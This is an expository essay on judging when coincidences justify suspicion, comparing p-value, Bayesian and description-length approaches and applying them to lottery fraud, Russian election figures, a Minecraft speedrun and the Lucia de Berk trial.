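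Harker objects that this definition misses important features of surprise. Baras and Na'aman, in *What Makes Something Surprising?*, argue that an event must also matter to the person it surprises, and that it need not be improbable. *Why Throwing 92 Heads in a Row Is Not Surprising* defends its title's claim. But these disputes are partly about surprise as an emotion, which is different from suspicion. A traveller who meets an old friend in a distant country may be astonished without doubting that they met by chance. Horwich's condition is more useful as an account of when an outcome should make us doubt our assumptions. Maguire, Moser and colleagues, in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, similarly describe surprising observations as those that undermine an existing model and imply a different cause.

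### Sober's objection

Elliott Sober, one of the three philosophers who reviewed Dembski's 1998 book, argues that we can't reject a hypothesis merely because it made the data improbable. If a hypothesis rules something out and that thing happens, the hypothesis is false, by the argument logicians call *modus tollens*. Sober considers the argument invalid if "rules out" is weakened to "makes very improbable", a version he calls *probabilistic modus tollens*. A true hypothesis often makes the data very improbable, as the fair-coin hypothesis does for any exact sequence of 1,000 tosses.

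Naming a focal event in advance deals with that example, but not with Sober's general point. Suppose a cupboard contains two urns. In the first, one ball in 1,000 is white, and in the second, one in 100,000. Somebody takes out one of the urns, and the null hypothesis is that it is the first. A tester who has named "white" as her focal event draws a white ball. This had a probability of 0.001 under the null hypothesis, so she rejects that hypothesis at the 0.005 level. Yet a white ball is 100 times more probable from the first urn than from the second, which is the only alternative.

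The tester will make this mistake only once in 1,000 draws from the first urn, but that is a poor reason to prefer the second urn after seeing a white ball. If she knows the alternatives, she should use them in designing her test. The dispute is about what she should do when she doesn't know them.

### How people judge coincidences

Psychologists have tested whether people reason as Laplace and Horwich describe. Griffiths (2004), in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, defines a coincidence as an event that supports a hypothesis, but not strongly enough to make us accept it. The likelihood ratio favours the hypothesis over chance, but the prior odds are against it. On 11 September 2002, a year after the World Trade Center attacks, a three-digit New York lottery produced 9-1-1, and the authorities opened an internal investigation. The result had a probability of 1 in 1,000 under a fair draw,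 so no rival can have a likelihood ratio above 1,000 over chance. Even a rival that guaranteed 9-1-1 would remain less probable than chance if its prior odds were below 1 in 1,000.

Griffiths contrasts his account with the philosopher George Schlesinger's proposal that coincidences are events of an improbable kind. If we sort sequences of tosses by their number of heads, four heads in four tosses is a kind with probability 0.0625. Fifteen heads in 23 tosses is slightly less probable, at 0.058, but nobody finds it remarkable. Griffiths's rival hypothesis is that something influences the coin, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. For N heads in n tosses, the likelihood ratio is then

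2ⁿ / [(n + 1) × the number of sequences with N heads]

This ratio is 3.2 for four heads in four tosses and 0.7 for 15 heads in 23 tosses, so only the four heads favour an influence. The factor n + 1 corrects for the larger number of possible head counts in a longer sequence.

To test the theory, Griffiths gave 101 Stanford undergraduates the results of eight experiments with 100 trials each. About half read that each trial was a toss of a fair coin in front of someone who claimed psychokinetic powers. The rest read that each trial was the birth of a rat whose mother had received a drug meant to affect the sex of her young. The numbers of heads or males were the same in both stories: 47, 51, 55, 59, 63, 70, 87 and 99. Some students rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was that the person had psychic powers or that the drug worked. The others classified each result as "just a coincidence" or "compelling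 evidence".

As the counts rose, ratings of the influence rose and fewer students chose "coincidence", but both changes came at lower counts for the rats than for the coins. The correlation between the average rating of a result and the proportion who called it a coincidence was −0.98, although different students had answered the two questions. Griffiths also estimated the prior probability implied by each student's answers. In the groups that classified results, the median was 0.0004 for psychokinesis and 0.23 for the drug. The table applies his formula to these medians.

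| Heads or males in 100 trials | Likelihood ratio | Probability of psychokinesis | Probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.2 | 0.00008 | 0.06 |
| 63 | 3.7 | 0.0015 | 0.52 |
| 70 | 427 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 87 | 1.8 × 10¹² | nearly 1 | nearly 1 |

The experiment is good evidence that prior plausibility affects what people call a coincidence, but weaker evidence that they weigh likelihood ratios correctly. The students treated 87 heads much as they treated 63 male rats, although the likelihood ratios differ by a factor of about 500 billion and the median prior odds by a factor of only about 750. Griffiths's model can fit these answers because it estimates a separate prior for each student, and some of the priors for psychokinesis can be practically zero. The students may instead have given the extreme counts less weight than the formula does, and Griffiths notes that their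 ratings were more cautious than the model's at the extremes.

In an earlier study, *Randomness and Coincidences* (2001), Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 93 undergraduates how big a coincidence it would be to meet people with certain birthdays. Some of the 14 sets of dates had no obvious connection, while others shared a day, a week, a month or a day of the month, sometimes with unrelated dates mixed in. The model compared the hypothesis that the birthdays were random with a list of possible regularities. The students ranked the sets almost as the model did, with a rank correlation of 0.94. They rated four birthdays in one month as a bigger coincidence than the model predicted. They also rated larger sets of unrelated dates as bigger coincidences, perhaps because more dates gave them more chances to find a pattern. Another 120 students rated how random the same sets looked, and their answers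 were nearly the reverse of the first group's, with a correlation of −0.94.

These students can't have been ranking the sets by probability, because any four exact dates are as probable as any other four. They were responding to something like the likelihood ratio. But the researchers chose the list of regularities, so the study doesn't establish which regularities an investigator is entitled to consider.

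In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) conclude that people judge the strength of coincidences accurately. They suggest that superstitious conclusions come from overestimating how plausible new causal forces are. On this account, someone who sees a divine message in the digits 9-1-1 overestimates the prior odds of such a message.

### Donna's win by Bayes' theorem

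John's accusers can now reply to him directly if they are willing to assign numbers to their suspicions. The first, second and fourth of these figures are illustrative assumptions.

- Before the draw, the probability that somebody has rigged it is 1 in 1,000.
- If somebody has rigged it, the probability that Donna wins is 1 in 20.
- If the draw is fair, the probability that Donna wins is 3 in 10,000,000.
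- If somebody has rigged it, the other players share the remaining 19 chances in 20 in proportion to their tickets.

The likelihood ratio is 1/20 divided by 3/10,000,000, or about 167,000. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so Donna's win raises the odds to about 167 to 1 in favour of rigging, or a probability of 99.4 per cent.

If a stranger with three tickets wins instead, the win is 0.95 times as probable under rigging as under a fair draw. The odds of rigging therefore fall only slightly, from 1:999 to about 1:1,050. John was right that Donna and the stranger had the same chance in a fair draw, but he overlooked that their chances in a rigged draw were very different.

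The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. If rigging had a prior probability of one in a million, the odds of rigging after Donna's win would be only about 1 to 6. Hindsight may also inflate the figure of 1 in 20, because an accuser who already knows that Donna won may exaggerate how obvious a beneficiary she was. Suppose a rigged draw would certainly favour one of N people with three tickets each, each equally likely to benefit. If one of them wins, the likelihood ratio is 1 / (N × 3 × 10⁻⁷), the reciprocal of the p-value after a Bonferroni correction for N events.

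The correction for hindsight is therefore built into the rival hypothesis. Its probabilities for the possible winners must sum to one, so each additional beneficiary reduces the share of the rest. With 1,000 beneficiaries, the odds after Donna's win are about 3.3 to 1 in favor of rigging. With 130,000, they are about 39 to 1 against, even though the corrected p-value of 0.039 is significant at the 0.05 level. The test and the Bayesian calculation use the same likelihood ratio here, but only the Bayesian calculation multiplies it by prior odds.

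### The rival that fits every outcome

A Bayesian who invents rivals after seeing the outcome faces the problem of hindsight again. Suppose a coin produces 1,000 irregular tosses, and somebody suggests that a cheat fixed the coin to give exactly this sequence. That hypothesis gives the outcome a probability of 1, compared with 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for chance, so the likelihood ratio is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But we could invent a similar hypothesis to fit any other sequence equally well. If we compare likelihoods alone, as Sober recommends, the evidence will always favour such a hypothesis over chance. He can reply that evidence may favour a hypothesis without making it believable, but then we need something other than likelihoods to decide what to believe.

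In the Bayesian account, a hypothesis made to fit the observed sequence gets a very low prior. After 1,000 tosses, the hypothesis that somebody fixed the coin to produce exactly that sequence has a likelihood 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times that of a fair coin. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence, and their prior probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If we think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody fixed the coin, and have no idea which sequence they chose, each hypothesis gets a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ / 1,000. The likelihood ratio of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cancels the 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the odds that somebody fixed the coin are the same as before the tosses.

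A uniform prior would also make us indifferent to 1,000 zeros. To treat them as suspicious, we must think a cheat more likely to choose them than a particular jumble. One way to express this is to give the hypothesis "fixed to produce x" a prior proportional to 2^−K(x), using the prefix complexity K because its weights add up to at most 1. Suppose we give chance a prior of 1/2 and divide the other half by these weights. The halves cancel, and the odds on "fixed to produce x" are

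2^−K(x) / P(x)

where P(x) is the probability of x under chance. This is what the gambler collects if she has divided her dollar among single outcomes with the same weights. If 50 bits are enough to describe 1,000 zeros, the odds are 2⁹⁵⁰ to 1 in favour of a fixed coin. For an irregular sequence, K(x) is about 1,000 bits or slightly more, so the outcome gives us no reason to abandon chance.

Any focal event A has a rival process that produces only outcomes in A, with the same relative probabilities as under chance. For example, if A is the event that every third bit alternates, the rival fixes those bits and tosses a fair coin for the rest. If A happens, the actual outcome is 1 / P(A) times as probable under the rival as under chance. If the rival has a prior weight of 2^−K(A), the odds in its favor over chance become 2^−K(A) / P(A), the reciprocal of the effective p-value.

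Vitányi gives this prior a physical interpretation. A computer running a program whose bits come from coin tosses is at least 2ⁿ⁻ℓ times as likely to produce x as n direct tosses are, where ℓ is the length in bits of the shortest program for x. But real cheats don't choose their programs by tossing coins, so this is an idealised picture of "some simple cause".

The two accounts can produce the same number, but it means something different in each. A tester who requires the ratio to be at least 1,000 will reject a true null hypothesis at most once in 1,000 trials, whether or not anything favours simple outcomes. A Bayesian can read the ratio as the odds on a real alternative only if the weights express reasonable prior beliefs. If she thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that something other than a fair coin produced the outcomes, she must also subtract about ten bits.

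### When simplicity and motive disagree

The accounts lead to different conclusions when a simple outcome is not one that a cause would make more likely. "John's fiercest critic wins" is about as short as "John's wife wins", so both get about the same penalty for description length. But few organisers would rig a lottery for a critic. If a rigged draw were less likely than a fair one to pick her, her win would be evidence that the draw was fair.

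Some suspicious outcomes look irregular because a cheat wanted them to. Griffiths and Tenenbaum report that people who invent sequences of coin tosses switch between heads and tails about 60 per cent of the time, while a fair coin switches half the time. A sequence with 600 switches in 1,000 opportunities is about 560 million times more probable if someone with this habit invented it than if a fair coin produced it. This is strong evidence of invention, but it amounts to only 29 bits, and the arbitrary constant in a general measure of complexity could easily be that large.

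They also discuss a study in which 1,770 people had to name a digit from 0 to 9, and 7 was the clear favourite. The psychologists who reported this suggested that 7 has fewer noticeable properties than the other digits. For example, 6 is even and a multiple of 3. So if somebody claims to have drawn a digit at random but may have made it up, 7 is more suspicious than 0 because it seems less special.

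Laplace's example, "Constantinople", has a meaning but no obvious internal pattern. A description for a bare universal computer would have to spell out nearly all 14 letters, which takes about 66 bits. With a dictionary of 100,000 words as background, 17 bits are enough. Adding the right background brings the description-length account closer to the Bayesian one. If investigators gave the shortest codes to the outcomes that cheats most often produce, code length would express the probability of each outcome under cheating. Choosing a language for the description-length account is much like choosing a prior for the Bayesian one, and hindsight can influence both choices.

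### Testing without a stated rival

A Bayesian comparison can fail if nobody has thought of the right hypothesis. In an example from Arbital's *Strictly confused*, a coin keeps landing two tails and then two heads, but we never consider that it might alternate this way. The fair-coin hypothesis gives this sequence the same probability as any other of the same length, so we can't tell from that probability that the hypothesis is wrong. If the only rival we consider is a double-headed coin, the first tail refutes it, and the fair coin remains our best hypothesis.

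A test based on description length could still reject the fair coin, because the sequence is easy to compress. Finding the short description does supply a rival explanation in a weak sense, since every focal event corresponds to a process that produces only outcomes in that event. But describing such a process doesn't identify who or what is responsible. A file compressor can find the repetition without any hypothesis about cheats or machinery, and an investigator can then look for a cause.

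People seem able to reason in this order. In another of Griffiths's experiments, 64 people watched cartoon cans of an unstable explosive. They learned that a can might explode by itself and that one explosion could set off the next after a short delay. Then 2, 3, 4 or 6 cans exploded at exactly the same moment. The questionnaire listed only two explanations, a chain reaction and separate spontaneous explosions, but participants could reject both and write their own. Nobody chose the chain reaction, and everyone who wrote an explanation described a hidden common cause. Most people who saw two cans explode together attributed the explosions to chance, while most who saw six did not.

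Forcing a choice between listed hypotheses can also create false confidence. If the astronomers who discovered pulsars had compared only randomly timed pulses with signals from an alien civilisation, the regular spacing of the pulses would have favoured the aliens by an enormous factor. A Bayesian can add a hypothesis of "something else", but must then say how probable it makes the data, and nobody can calculate that from causes not yet imagined. Weights based on complexity are one way to assign this probability.

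Testing without a rival explanation also helps when people disagree about motives. Two judges might start with very different opinions of Nicholas Caputo's honesty and still agree that getting at most one exception in 41 fair draws is practically impossible.

This defence doesn't remove Sober's objection. People easily mistake a small p-value for strong evidence for a rival. For 560 heads in 1,000 tosses, the p-value is about 1 in 6,000, but Griffiths's formula gives a likelihood ratio of only about 54 for a biased coin. Someone who thought bias had a 1 in 1,000 chance beforehand should still consider it unlikely. The gap between the two measures matters less for 1,000 zeros, because a fair coin is then implausible on any reasonable prior. An investigator can reject chance there without stating a rival, but she needs one before she can say that somebody cheated.

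### Does it matter when somebody thought of the hypothesis?

Horwich denies that successfully predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating a result people already knew. Bayes' theorem contains no term for when somebody proposed a hypothesis. Many scientists nevertheless blame hypotheses formed after the results are known for unreliable research. In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term *HARKing*, for "hypothesizing after results are known", to describe presenting such hypotheses as if they had been formed beforehand. In 2019 the psychologist Dorothy Bishop listed it as one of four major threats to reproducibility.

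One complaint is that HARKing hides the real risk of error. A researcher who tests 20 false hypotheses at the 0.05 level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result, but readers who see only that result will think the risk was 5 per cent. Another complaint, based on Mayo's work, is that a hypothesis chosen because it fits the data never faced a serious chance of failing.

Mohseni, in *HARKing*, accepts both descriptions but argues that neither explains why findings are false. The rate of false findings depends instead on how plausible the hypotheses were to begin with. Suppose that one hypothesis in ten is true, and that tests detect 80 per cent of true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of false ones. Of 1,000 hypotheses, 80 true and 45 false ones will be significant, so 36 per cent of the findings are false. A researcher who looks at the results first and then picks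 a significant hypothesis at random chooses from the same mixture, so her finding also has a 36 per cent chance of being false.

HARKing does harm if it leads researchers to less plausible hypotheses. If only 1 in 100 of the hypotheses they form after seeing the data is true, about 86 per cent of the significant ones will be false. If seeing the data instead leads them to better hypotheses, so that 30 in 100 are true, only about 13 per cent of the significant ones will be false. Mohseni doesn't defend HARKing, because it conceals information from readers and can lead them to overestimate how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand.

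Mohseni's argument fits the fixed coin. The hypothesis that somebody fixed the coin to give exactly these tosses is bad because it is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ equally arbitrary ones, and it would have been just as implausible before the tosses. But Mohseni's measure of reliability depends on the proportion of true hypotheses, which researchers seldom know. Mohseni replies that they can estimate it, though with difficulty, and can compare methods under different assumptions about it. A tester who fixes her hypothesis in advance has the advantage of controlling her risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis without any such estimate, though she still doesn't learn how many of her findings are true.

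When a sequence is written down can also matter to a Bayesian, because it affects how probable the evidence was. Suppose Rosencrantz writes down his 85 tosses in advance and, if he could control the coin, would reproduce them half the time. A match then multiplies the odds on control by 2⁸⁴. If he copies the tosses down afterwards, they will match whether or not he controls the coin, so the match leaves the odds unchanged. A Bayesian can explain this difference without a special rule about prediction, by accurately describing how the written sequence was produced.

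The same reasoning applies to discoveries in old data. Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths about 76 years apart. By 1696 he thought it "highly probable, not to say demonstrative" that they were a single comet, and Newton's physics made such an orbit credible. The comet returned in December 1758, as he had predicted. An old record of a comet on the same path in 1456 could have supported his theory in much the same way as its return did, provided he allowed for how many other records he had searched to find it.

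## Real disputes over patterns noticed afterwards

In principle, Halley could count the comet records he had searched. Most people who notice a suspicious pattern can't count the vast number of other things they might have noticed instead. Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller showed in *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989) how quickly such possibilities add up. When a woman won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months, newspapers gave the odds as 1 in 17 trillion, which is the chance that one particular person wins both times with a single ticket for each draw. The statisticians Stephen Samuels and George McCabe estimated that the chance of somebody, somewhere in the United States, winning twice was better than 1 in 30 over four months and better than even over seven years.

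Diaconis and Mosteller also gave a rule of thumb. If a property has c equally common values, a group of about 1.2√c people has an even chance of containing two who match. For birthdays, this gives 23 people. If a match in any of several unrelated properties would impress us equally, the group needs only about

1.2 / √(1/c₁ + 1/c₂ + …)

people. With three properties as varied as birthdays, 13 people are enough. For birthdays alone, 14 are enough if we also accept dates one day apart.

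### Florida's frequent winners

Lawrence Mower, a reporter at the *Palm Beach Post*, obtained a list of just over a million prizes of $600 or more that the Florida Lottery had paid between 1993 and 2013. Ten people had each claimed more than 80 of them. Mower asked three mathematicians whether anyone could be that lucky, and Arratia, Garibaldi and colleagues (2015) describe their answer in *Some people have all the luck*.

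The null hypothesis was that each of the ten had bought the winning tickets they claimed and spent no more than some plausible sum. Nobody knew what they had spent, so for each claimant the mathematicians calculated how much every one of Florida's 19 million residents would have to spend for the chance that any of them would win as often to reach one in a million. A claimant who had spent less than that would have been implausibly lucky.

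One man had claimed 252 prizes, including 57 of $5,000 in Play 4, a game in which a $1 bet on a four-digit number wins one time in 10,000. On average, 57 wins take 570,000 tickets. If he had spent only $175,000 on tickets, about the price of a house in Florida, his chance of at least 57 wins would have been 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying this by 19 million, a Bonferroni correction that accounts for every resident of the state, still gives only about one in a million. When the mathematicians included many of his prizes from other games, they found that he must have spent at least $2 million.

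This correction is generous, because very few Floridians spend the price of a house on lottery tickets. It also covers anyone who could have topped the list, so it doesn't matter that Mower picked the names from there.

A large number of prizes was weak evidence of cheating by itself. Another man had claimed 570, more than anyone else, but nearly all seem to have come from six winning bets. He had bet as much as $212 on a single Play 4 number, and the lottery recorded a winning $200 bet as 200 prizes. If he spent all his after-tax winnings, about $1.85 million, on such bets, his chance of doing so well was as high as 1 in 625. Arratia and colleagues concluded that he and one other claimant could just have been lucky, but that the remaining eight were either cheating or spending implausible sums.

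*Algorithm for detection of illegal discounting in North Carolina Education Lottery* (2022) objects that such estimates ignore small prizes, which regular players often spend on more tickets. Counting these prizes lowers the estimate of how much a gambler must have lost, but not of how many tickets he must have bought. Play 4 returns about half of what players stake, so a gambler who spent $2 million on it would still have needed about $1 million of his own money.

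Ruling out luck didn't show what the claimants had done. When Mower questioned them, some admitted buying winning tickets, a crime in Florida, from people who didn't want to claim the prizes themselves, often because the lottery would have deducted unpaid taxes or child support. Store clerks elsewhere had told customers that winning tickets were worthless and then claimed the prizes. According to the mathematicians' shorter account, *Some People Have All the Luck . . . Or Do They?* (2015), 52 Florida stores lost the right to sell tickets and police arrested six clerks.

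Shen mentions that Robert Mugabe won about $2,600 in a bank's lottery in 2000. That was a single draw, so there is no long record to test.

Reporters who later returned to Florida's records already knew what to look for. WUFT's *Florida lottery retailers rake in prizes* (2026) describes an analysis of almost 1.5 million claims from 2015 to 2025. About 50 store owners had claimed at least half of their own store's winning tickets worth $600 or more. One owner, with 118 wins, said he spent $3,000 to $4,000 a month on tickets. Skip Garibaldi, one of the mathematicians from the earlier study, calculated that the owner would have needed to spend $41,000 a month to win that often. The owner denies cheating, and the lottery has not accused him of it.

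### Ontario's ticket sellers

In Ontario, lottery retailers came under suspicion before a statistician examined the data. In 2001 a store clerk hid a $250,000 win from a customer, Bob Edmonds, and claimed the prize herself. The lottery corporation eventually agreed to pay him $200,000 if he kept the case confidential. Producers at the Canadian broadcaster CBC wondered whether there were other victims and asked the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal to examine the records, as he recounts in *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal* (2013).

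The hypothesis came from the Edmonds case, but Rosenthal could test it on more than 5,700 other major prizes, so he needed hardly any correction for hindsight. Sellers had won about 200 of the 5,713 prizes of $50,000 or more between 1999 and 2006. Under the null hypothesis, sellers win in proportion to what they spend on tickets. The number of wins to expect was hard to calculate because nobody knew how many sellers there were or how much they spent, so Rosenthal (2006) repeated the calculation under several assumptions in *Analysis of Insider Ontario Lottery Wins*.

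| Assumed number of sellers | Expected wins | Probability of 200 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 36,050, from a survey of stores | 35 | 6 × 10⁻⁸² |
| 60,000, from a lottery official's testimony | 57 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| 140,217, from the lottery corporation's late count | 133.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 101,174, without former staff, each spending 1.77 times the survey figure | 170.5 | 0.015 |

The second row shows the odds the press reported, one in a trillion trillion trillion trillion. The probability in the last row is about 10⁴⁶ times larger. If we combined the extra spending with the full count of 140,217, we would expect about 236 wins, more than the sellers had. Rosenthal had a good reason not to do this, because the full count included people who no longer worked in the stores. But the example shows that a tiny probability can be very sensitive to a doubtful count.

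The evidence from instant tickets was more robust. Sellers won about 61 major prizes on these tickets, when only 20 would be expected even under the assumptions in the last row. The probability of winning at least that many by chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so it would still be tiny even if Rosenthal had chosen this category from a thousand others. He also checked the lottery corporation's own employees, who won about five major prizes when between four and five were expected.

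Later evidence supported Rosenthal. Ontario's ombudsman concluded that the corporation had paid out millions of dollars on dishonest claims. A store owner pleaded guilty to cashing a ticket worth $5.7 million that belonged to four friends. Rosenthal could estimate how many prizes had gone to the wrong people, but identifying any particular theft took police work.

### Whole percentages in Russian elections

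After Russia's parliamentary election of December 2007, two bloggers noticed that unusually many polling stations had reported percentages ending in 0 or 5. The Moscow Times' *Voting Figures Look a Bit Too Round* identifies one of the bloggers as the chemist Maxim Pshenichnikov. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014) later analysed the pattern across seven elections in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*.

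Their explanation is that officials who invent a result like to report a round percentage. An official who wants a turnout of 85 per cent at a station with 1,755 registered voters must report 1,492 ballots. Stations report only numbers of ballots, and 1,492 is not a round number, so an official who merely rounds the counts would not usually produce a round percentage.

For the null hypothesis, they gave each station its official turnout and level of support for the leading candidate or party, then simulated voters who decided independently with those probabilities. This allows for any amount of difference between towns and villages. Such differences could explain why many stations have a turnout near 85 per cent, but not why more of them report 85.0 than 85.3.

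They also had to decide which percentages to count as round. The bloggers had noticed multiples of five, but someone else could have picked even numbers or multiples of ten. They avoided choosing among these by counting every station whose turnout or leader's share was within 0.05 percentage points of any whole number. About 19 per cent of stations should qualify by chance.

In 2000 and 2003 the number of such stations was normal. In every election from 2004 to 2012, it exceeded the number in all 10,000 simulations. The excess over the simulated average was usually about 1,000 stations, and almost 2,000 in 2008. The reported p-value, below 0.0001, is the smallest that 10,000 simulations can establish. With 90,000 stations, an excess of 1,000 is more than eight standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. The researchers found no excess of half-integer percentages such as 85.5,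 and no excess of whole percentages in elections in Spain, Germany and Poland.

By 2018 the pattern was known, so a new election could test it. *Putin's peaks* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2018) found that the excess had returned to about its 2008 level, and that for turnout alone it was the highest yet. *Suspect peaks in Russia's “referendum” results* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenitchnikov, 2020) counted 3,670 extra stations in the 2020 vote on constitutional changes, a new record.

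Shen reproduces Alexei Kupriyanov's plot of the 2018 results, where each point is a polling station, positioned by its turnout and its support for Putin. The points form a visible grid at whole percentages. Shen thinks it is far from obvious which test to apply to the grid, or how to estimate its complexity. Counting whole percentages avoids that problem by testing a simpler event.

There was also direct evidence of fraud in 2018. The monitoring organisation Golos documented ballot stuffing at several stations. Polish observers counted voters on video from three stations in Kabardino-Balkaria and estimated turnout at 21 to 34 per cent, while officials reported 76 to 86 per cent. Sergei Shpilkin told RFE/RL that Putin might have received more than 10 million falsified votes. The excess of whole percentages can't establish such a total, because forgers need not choose round figures and some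 ballots at dishonest stations may be genuine.

Smaller patterns turned up in individual towns. In Klintsy in 2020, nearly all the odd-numbered stations reported a turnout of 90.0 per cent and nearly all the even-numbered ones 91.0 per cent. Nobody would have predicted this pattern, but a description-length penalty can correct for the fact that it was noticed afterwards. Suppose 20 stations fit the rule perfectly and each has 1,500 voters. Each station has at most about a 5 per cent chance of landing on a given tenth of a percentage point, so the probability that all 20 fit is about 10⁻²⁶, which gives 86 bits of evidence. Naming two percentages to one decimal place takes about 20 bits, picking one of Russia's roughly 2,700 electoral constituencies takes 11, and the odd-even rule takes a few more, which leaves about 50 bits.

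The penalty also weakens the evidence from a coincidence in Saratov's 2016 results. Many stations there reported a turnout of 64.3 per cent and a vote of 62.2 per cent for the ruling party, and Kobak and colleagues note that multiplying the two gives exactly 40.0 per cent of registered voters. About one in every hundred such products rounds to a multiple of ten per cent, and there are many cities and many ways to combine two figures. The repetition of the same two figures at so many stations is far more suspicious.

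### Three ratios in Sevastopol

The official results of the 2014 vote in Sevastopol on joining Russia listed 306,258 registered voters, 274,101 ballots and 262,041 votes in favour. The turnout was 89.5000 per cent and the share in favour was 95.6002 per cent. Someone could have produced the number of ballots by taking 89.5 per cent of the registered voters, and the number of votes in favour by taking 95.6 per cent of the ballots, rounding each to the nearest whole number.

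Shen cites an estimate that, after correction, the probability of this anomaly is at most 0.1 per cent. The estimate also uses a third ratio. The 9,250 votes for the other option were 3.53 per cent of the votes in favour, again to the nearest person. About one numerator in 307, one in 273 and one in 26 would be as round for the three ratios respectively. If the numerators are otherwise unpredictable, all three ratios will be this round about once in 2.2 million cases.

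The estimate then multiplies this probability by several safety factors: 1.5 for each ratio, in case some numerators are more likely than their neighbours; 10 for other ratios that somebody might have tried; 6 for the simultaneous vote in the rest of Crimea; and another 10 for anything overlooked. Their product is about 2,000, which raises the probability to roughly 1 in 1,000.

The third ratio adds little to the evidence. It makes the coincidence 26 times less probable, but few people would think of dividing the votes for one option by the votes for the other. If the factor of 10 for other ratios is needed only because of this one, then including it means dividing that 26 by 15 in all, which makes the evidence less than twice as strong.

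All these factors are guesses, and a sceptic could choose larger ones. But Shen points out that both the grid and the overly round ratios had appeared in earlier votes, so it isn't quite fair to treat them as patterns found only in hindsight. The result is significant by the usual standards of science, though its probability is a thousand times higher than Borel's limit of one in a million.

### Dream's lucky streams

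In late 2020, volunteer moderators investigated a player known as Dream, who competed to finish the video game *Minecraft* as fast as possible. Finishing requires two items that the game gives out at random. During six livestreams, Dream received ender pearls in 42 of 262 trades, although the chance in each trade was about 4.7 per cent. He also got blaze rods from 211 of the 305 enemies that could drop one, against a chance of 50 per cent each. The odds against luck this good were about 177 billion to one for the pearls and 113 billion to one for the rods. The null hypothesis was unusually definite because anyone could read these chances in the game's code.

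Combining the p-values for the two results by Fisher's method gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The moderators had looked at these streams because Dream seemed lucky in them, so they corrected for the choice of streams, for the other players whose luck might have attracted attention, and for the other random features of the game. They also allowed for the possibility that he stopped playing after a lucky result. Their final figure was 1 in 7.5 trillion.

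Dream commissioned a reply from an anonymous astrophysicist, who made larger corrections and arrived at a probability of about 1 in 10 million. The astrophysicist also argued for including five earlier streams, in which Dream's luck had been ordinary. Including them would be right for testing whether he had been lucky over his whole career, but it would dilute the evidence if somebody had changed the game between the two series. A correction for picking the six streams is more appropriate, and it needn't be large, because there are only 66 ways to choose a run of consecutive streams from eleven.

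The two estimates differ by a factor of 750,000, but both are below one in a million. In May 2021 Dream admitted that he had been playing with a modification that changed the chances, but said he hadn't known it. As in Caputo's ballot draws, the statistics are evidence against the stated chances, but they don't implicate a particular person and can't settle whether Dream knew.

### Lucia de Berk

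In September 2001 a baby died unexpectedly overnight at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague, and the hospital recorded a natural death. Gill (2009) said in a lecture that a nurse then went to the chief paediatrician with a "bad feeling" because her colleague Lucia de Berk had been on duty again. According to Derksen's *The Fabrication of Facts* (2007), a list of incidents connected with de Berk was already circulating in the hospital. The hospital sent her on leave that month, police arrested her in December, and in 2003 a court sentenced her to life in prison for a series of murders (Fenton and Gill, 2021).

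The prosecutor asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist with statistical training, whether her presence at so many incidents could be a coincidence. An incident was roughly an occasion when a patient needed resuscitation. Elffers used figures from the children's hospital and from two wards of another hospital where she had worked.

| Ward | Shifts | De Berk's shifts | Incidents | Incidents on her shifts |
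|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 336 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |

Elffers's null hypothesis was that an incident was equally likely on every shift, whoever was on duty. Under that hypothesis, the probability that all eight incidents at the children's hospital would fall on her shifts is about 1 in 9 million. To correct for hindsight, he multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, which gave a little less than 1 in 300,000. He made no such correction for the other two wards because she was already a suspect. He multiplied the results for all three wards and told the court that the probability was less than 1 in 342 million.

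In *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, Meester, Collins and colleagues (2006), two of whom had been expert witnesses for the defence, criticise each step of Elffers's calculation. Multiplying the p-values from different wards is wrong, because a nurse with average luck on each of 20 wards would then have a combined p-value of about one in a million. Fisher's method converts Elffers's product into a p-value of about 1 in 1.6 million, so this mistake exaggerated the evidence by a factor of about 200, though the corrected figure would still have looked damning.

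They also call the factor of 27 arbitrary, because Elffers could have corrected for every nurse in the hospital, or in the country. With 200,000 nurses, an illustrative figure, the result for the children's hospital would have risen from 1 in 9 million to about 0.02. They prefer to discard the data that first aroused suspicion and test only the Red Cross wards. The probability there is 0.0038 if we pool the wards, and 0.022 if we allow each ward its own rate of incidents. Neither is below the threshold of 0.001 that Elffers had set.

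Incidents also depend on more than chance and murder. More patients die at night, one crisis can lead to another, and nurses don't choose their shifts at random. Nurses told the researchers that dying patients often die when a nurse they feel comfortable with is on duty. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong try to allow for differences between nurses in *Elementary Statistics on Trial*. They suppose that each nurse has her own rate of incidents, drawn from an exponential distribution. On average, a nurse with de Berk's 201 shifts would see 3.18 incidents. The probability that such a nurse sees at least 14 is then

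(3.18 / 4.18)¹⁴

or about 1 in 46. With the same totals but identical nurses, it is about 1 in 3 million.

The assumed variation is considerable, though they describe it as modest. Under that assumption, if two nurses are picked at random, there is a two-thirds chance that one has at least twice the other's rate. So 1 in 46 isn't necessarily the true probability, but it does show that the result depends on how much nurses differ, which nobody had measured.

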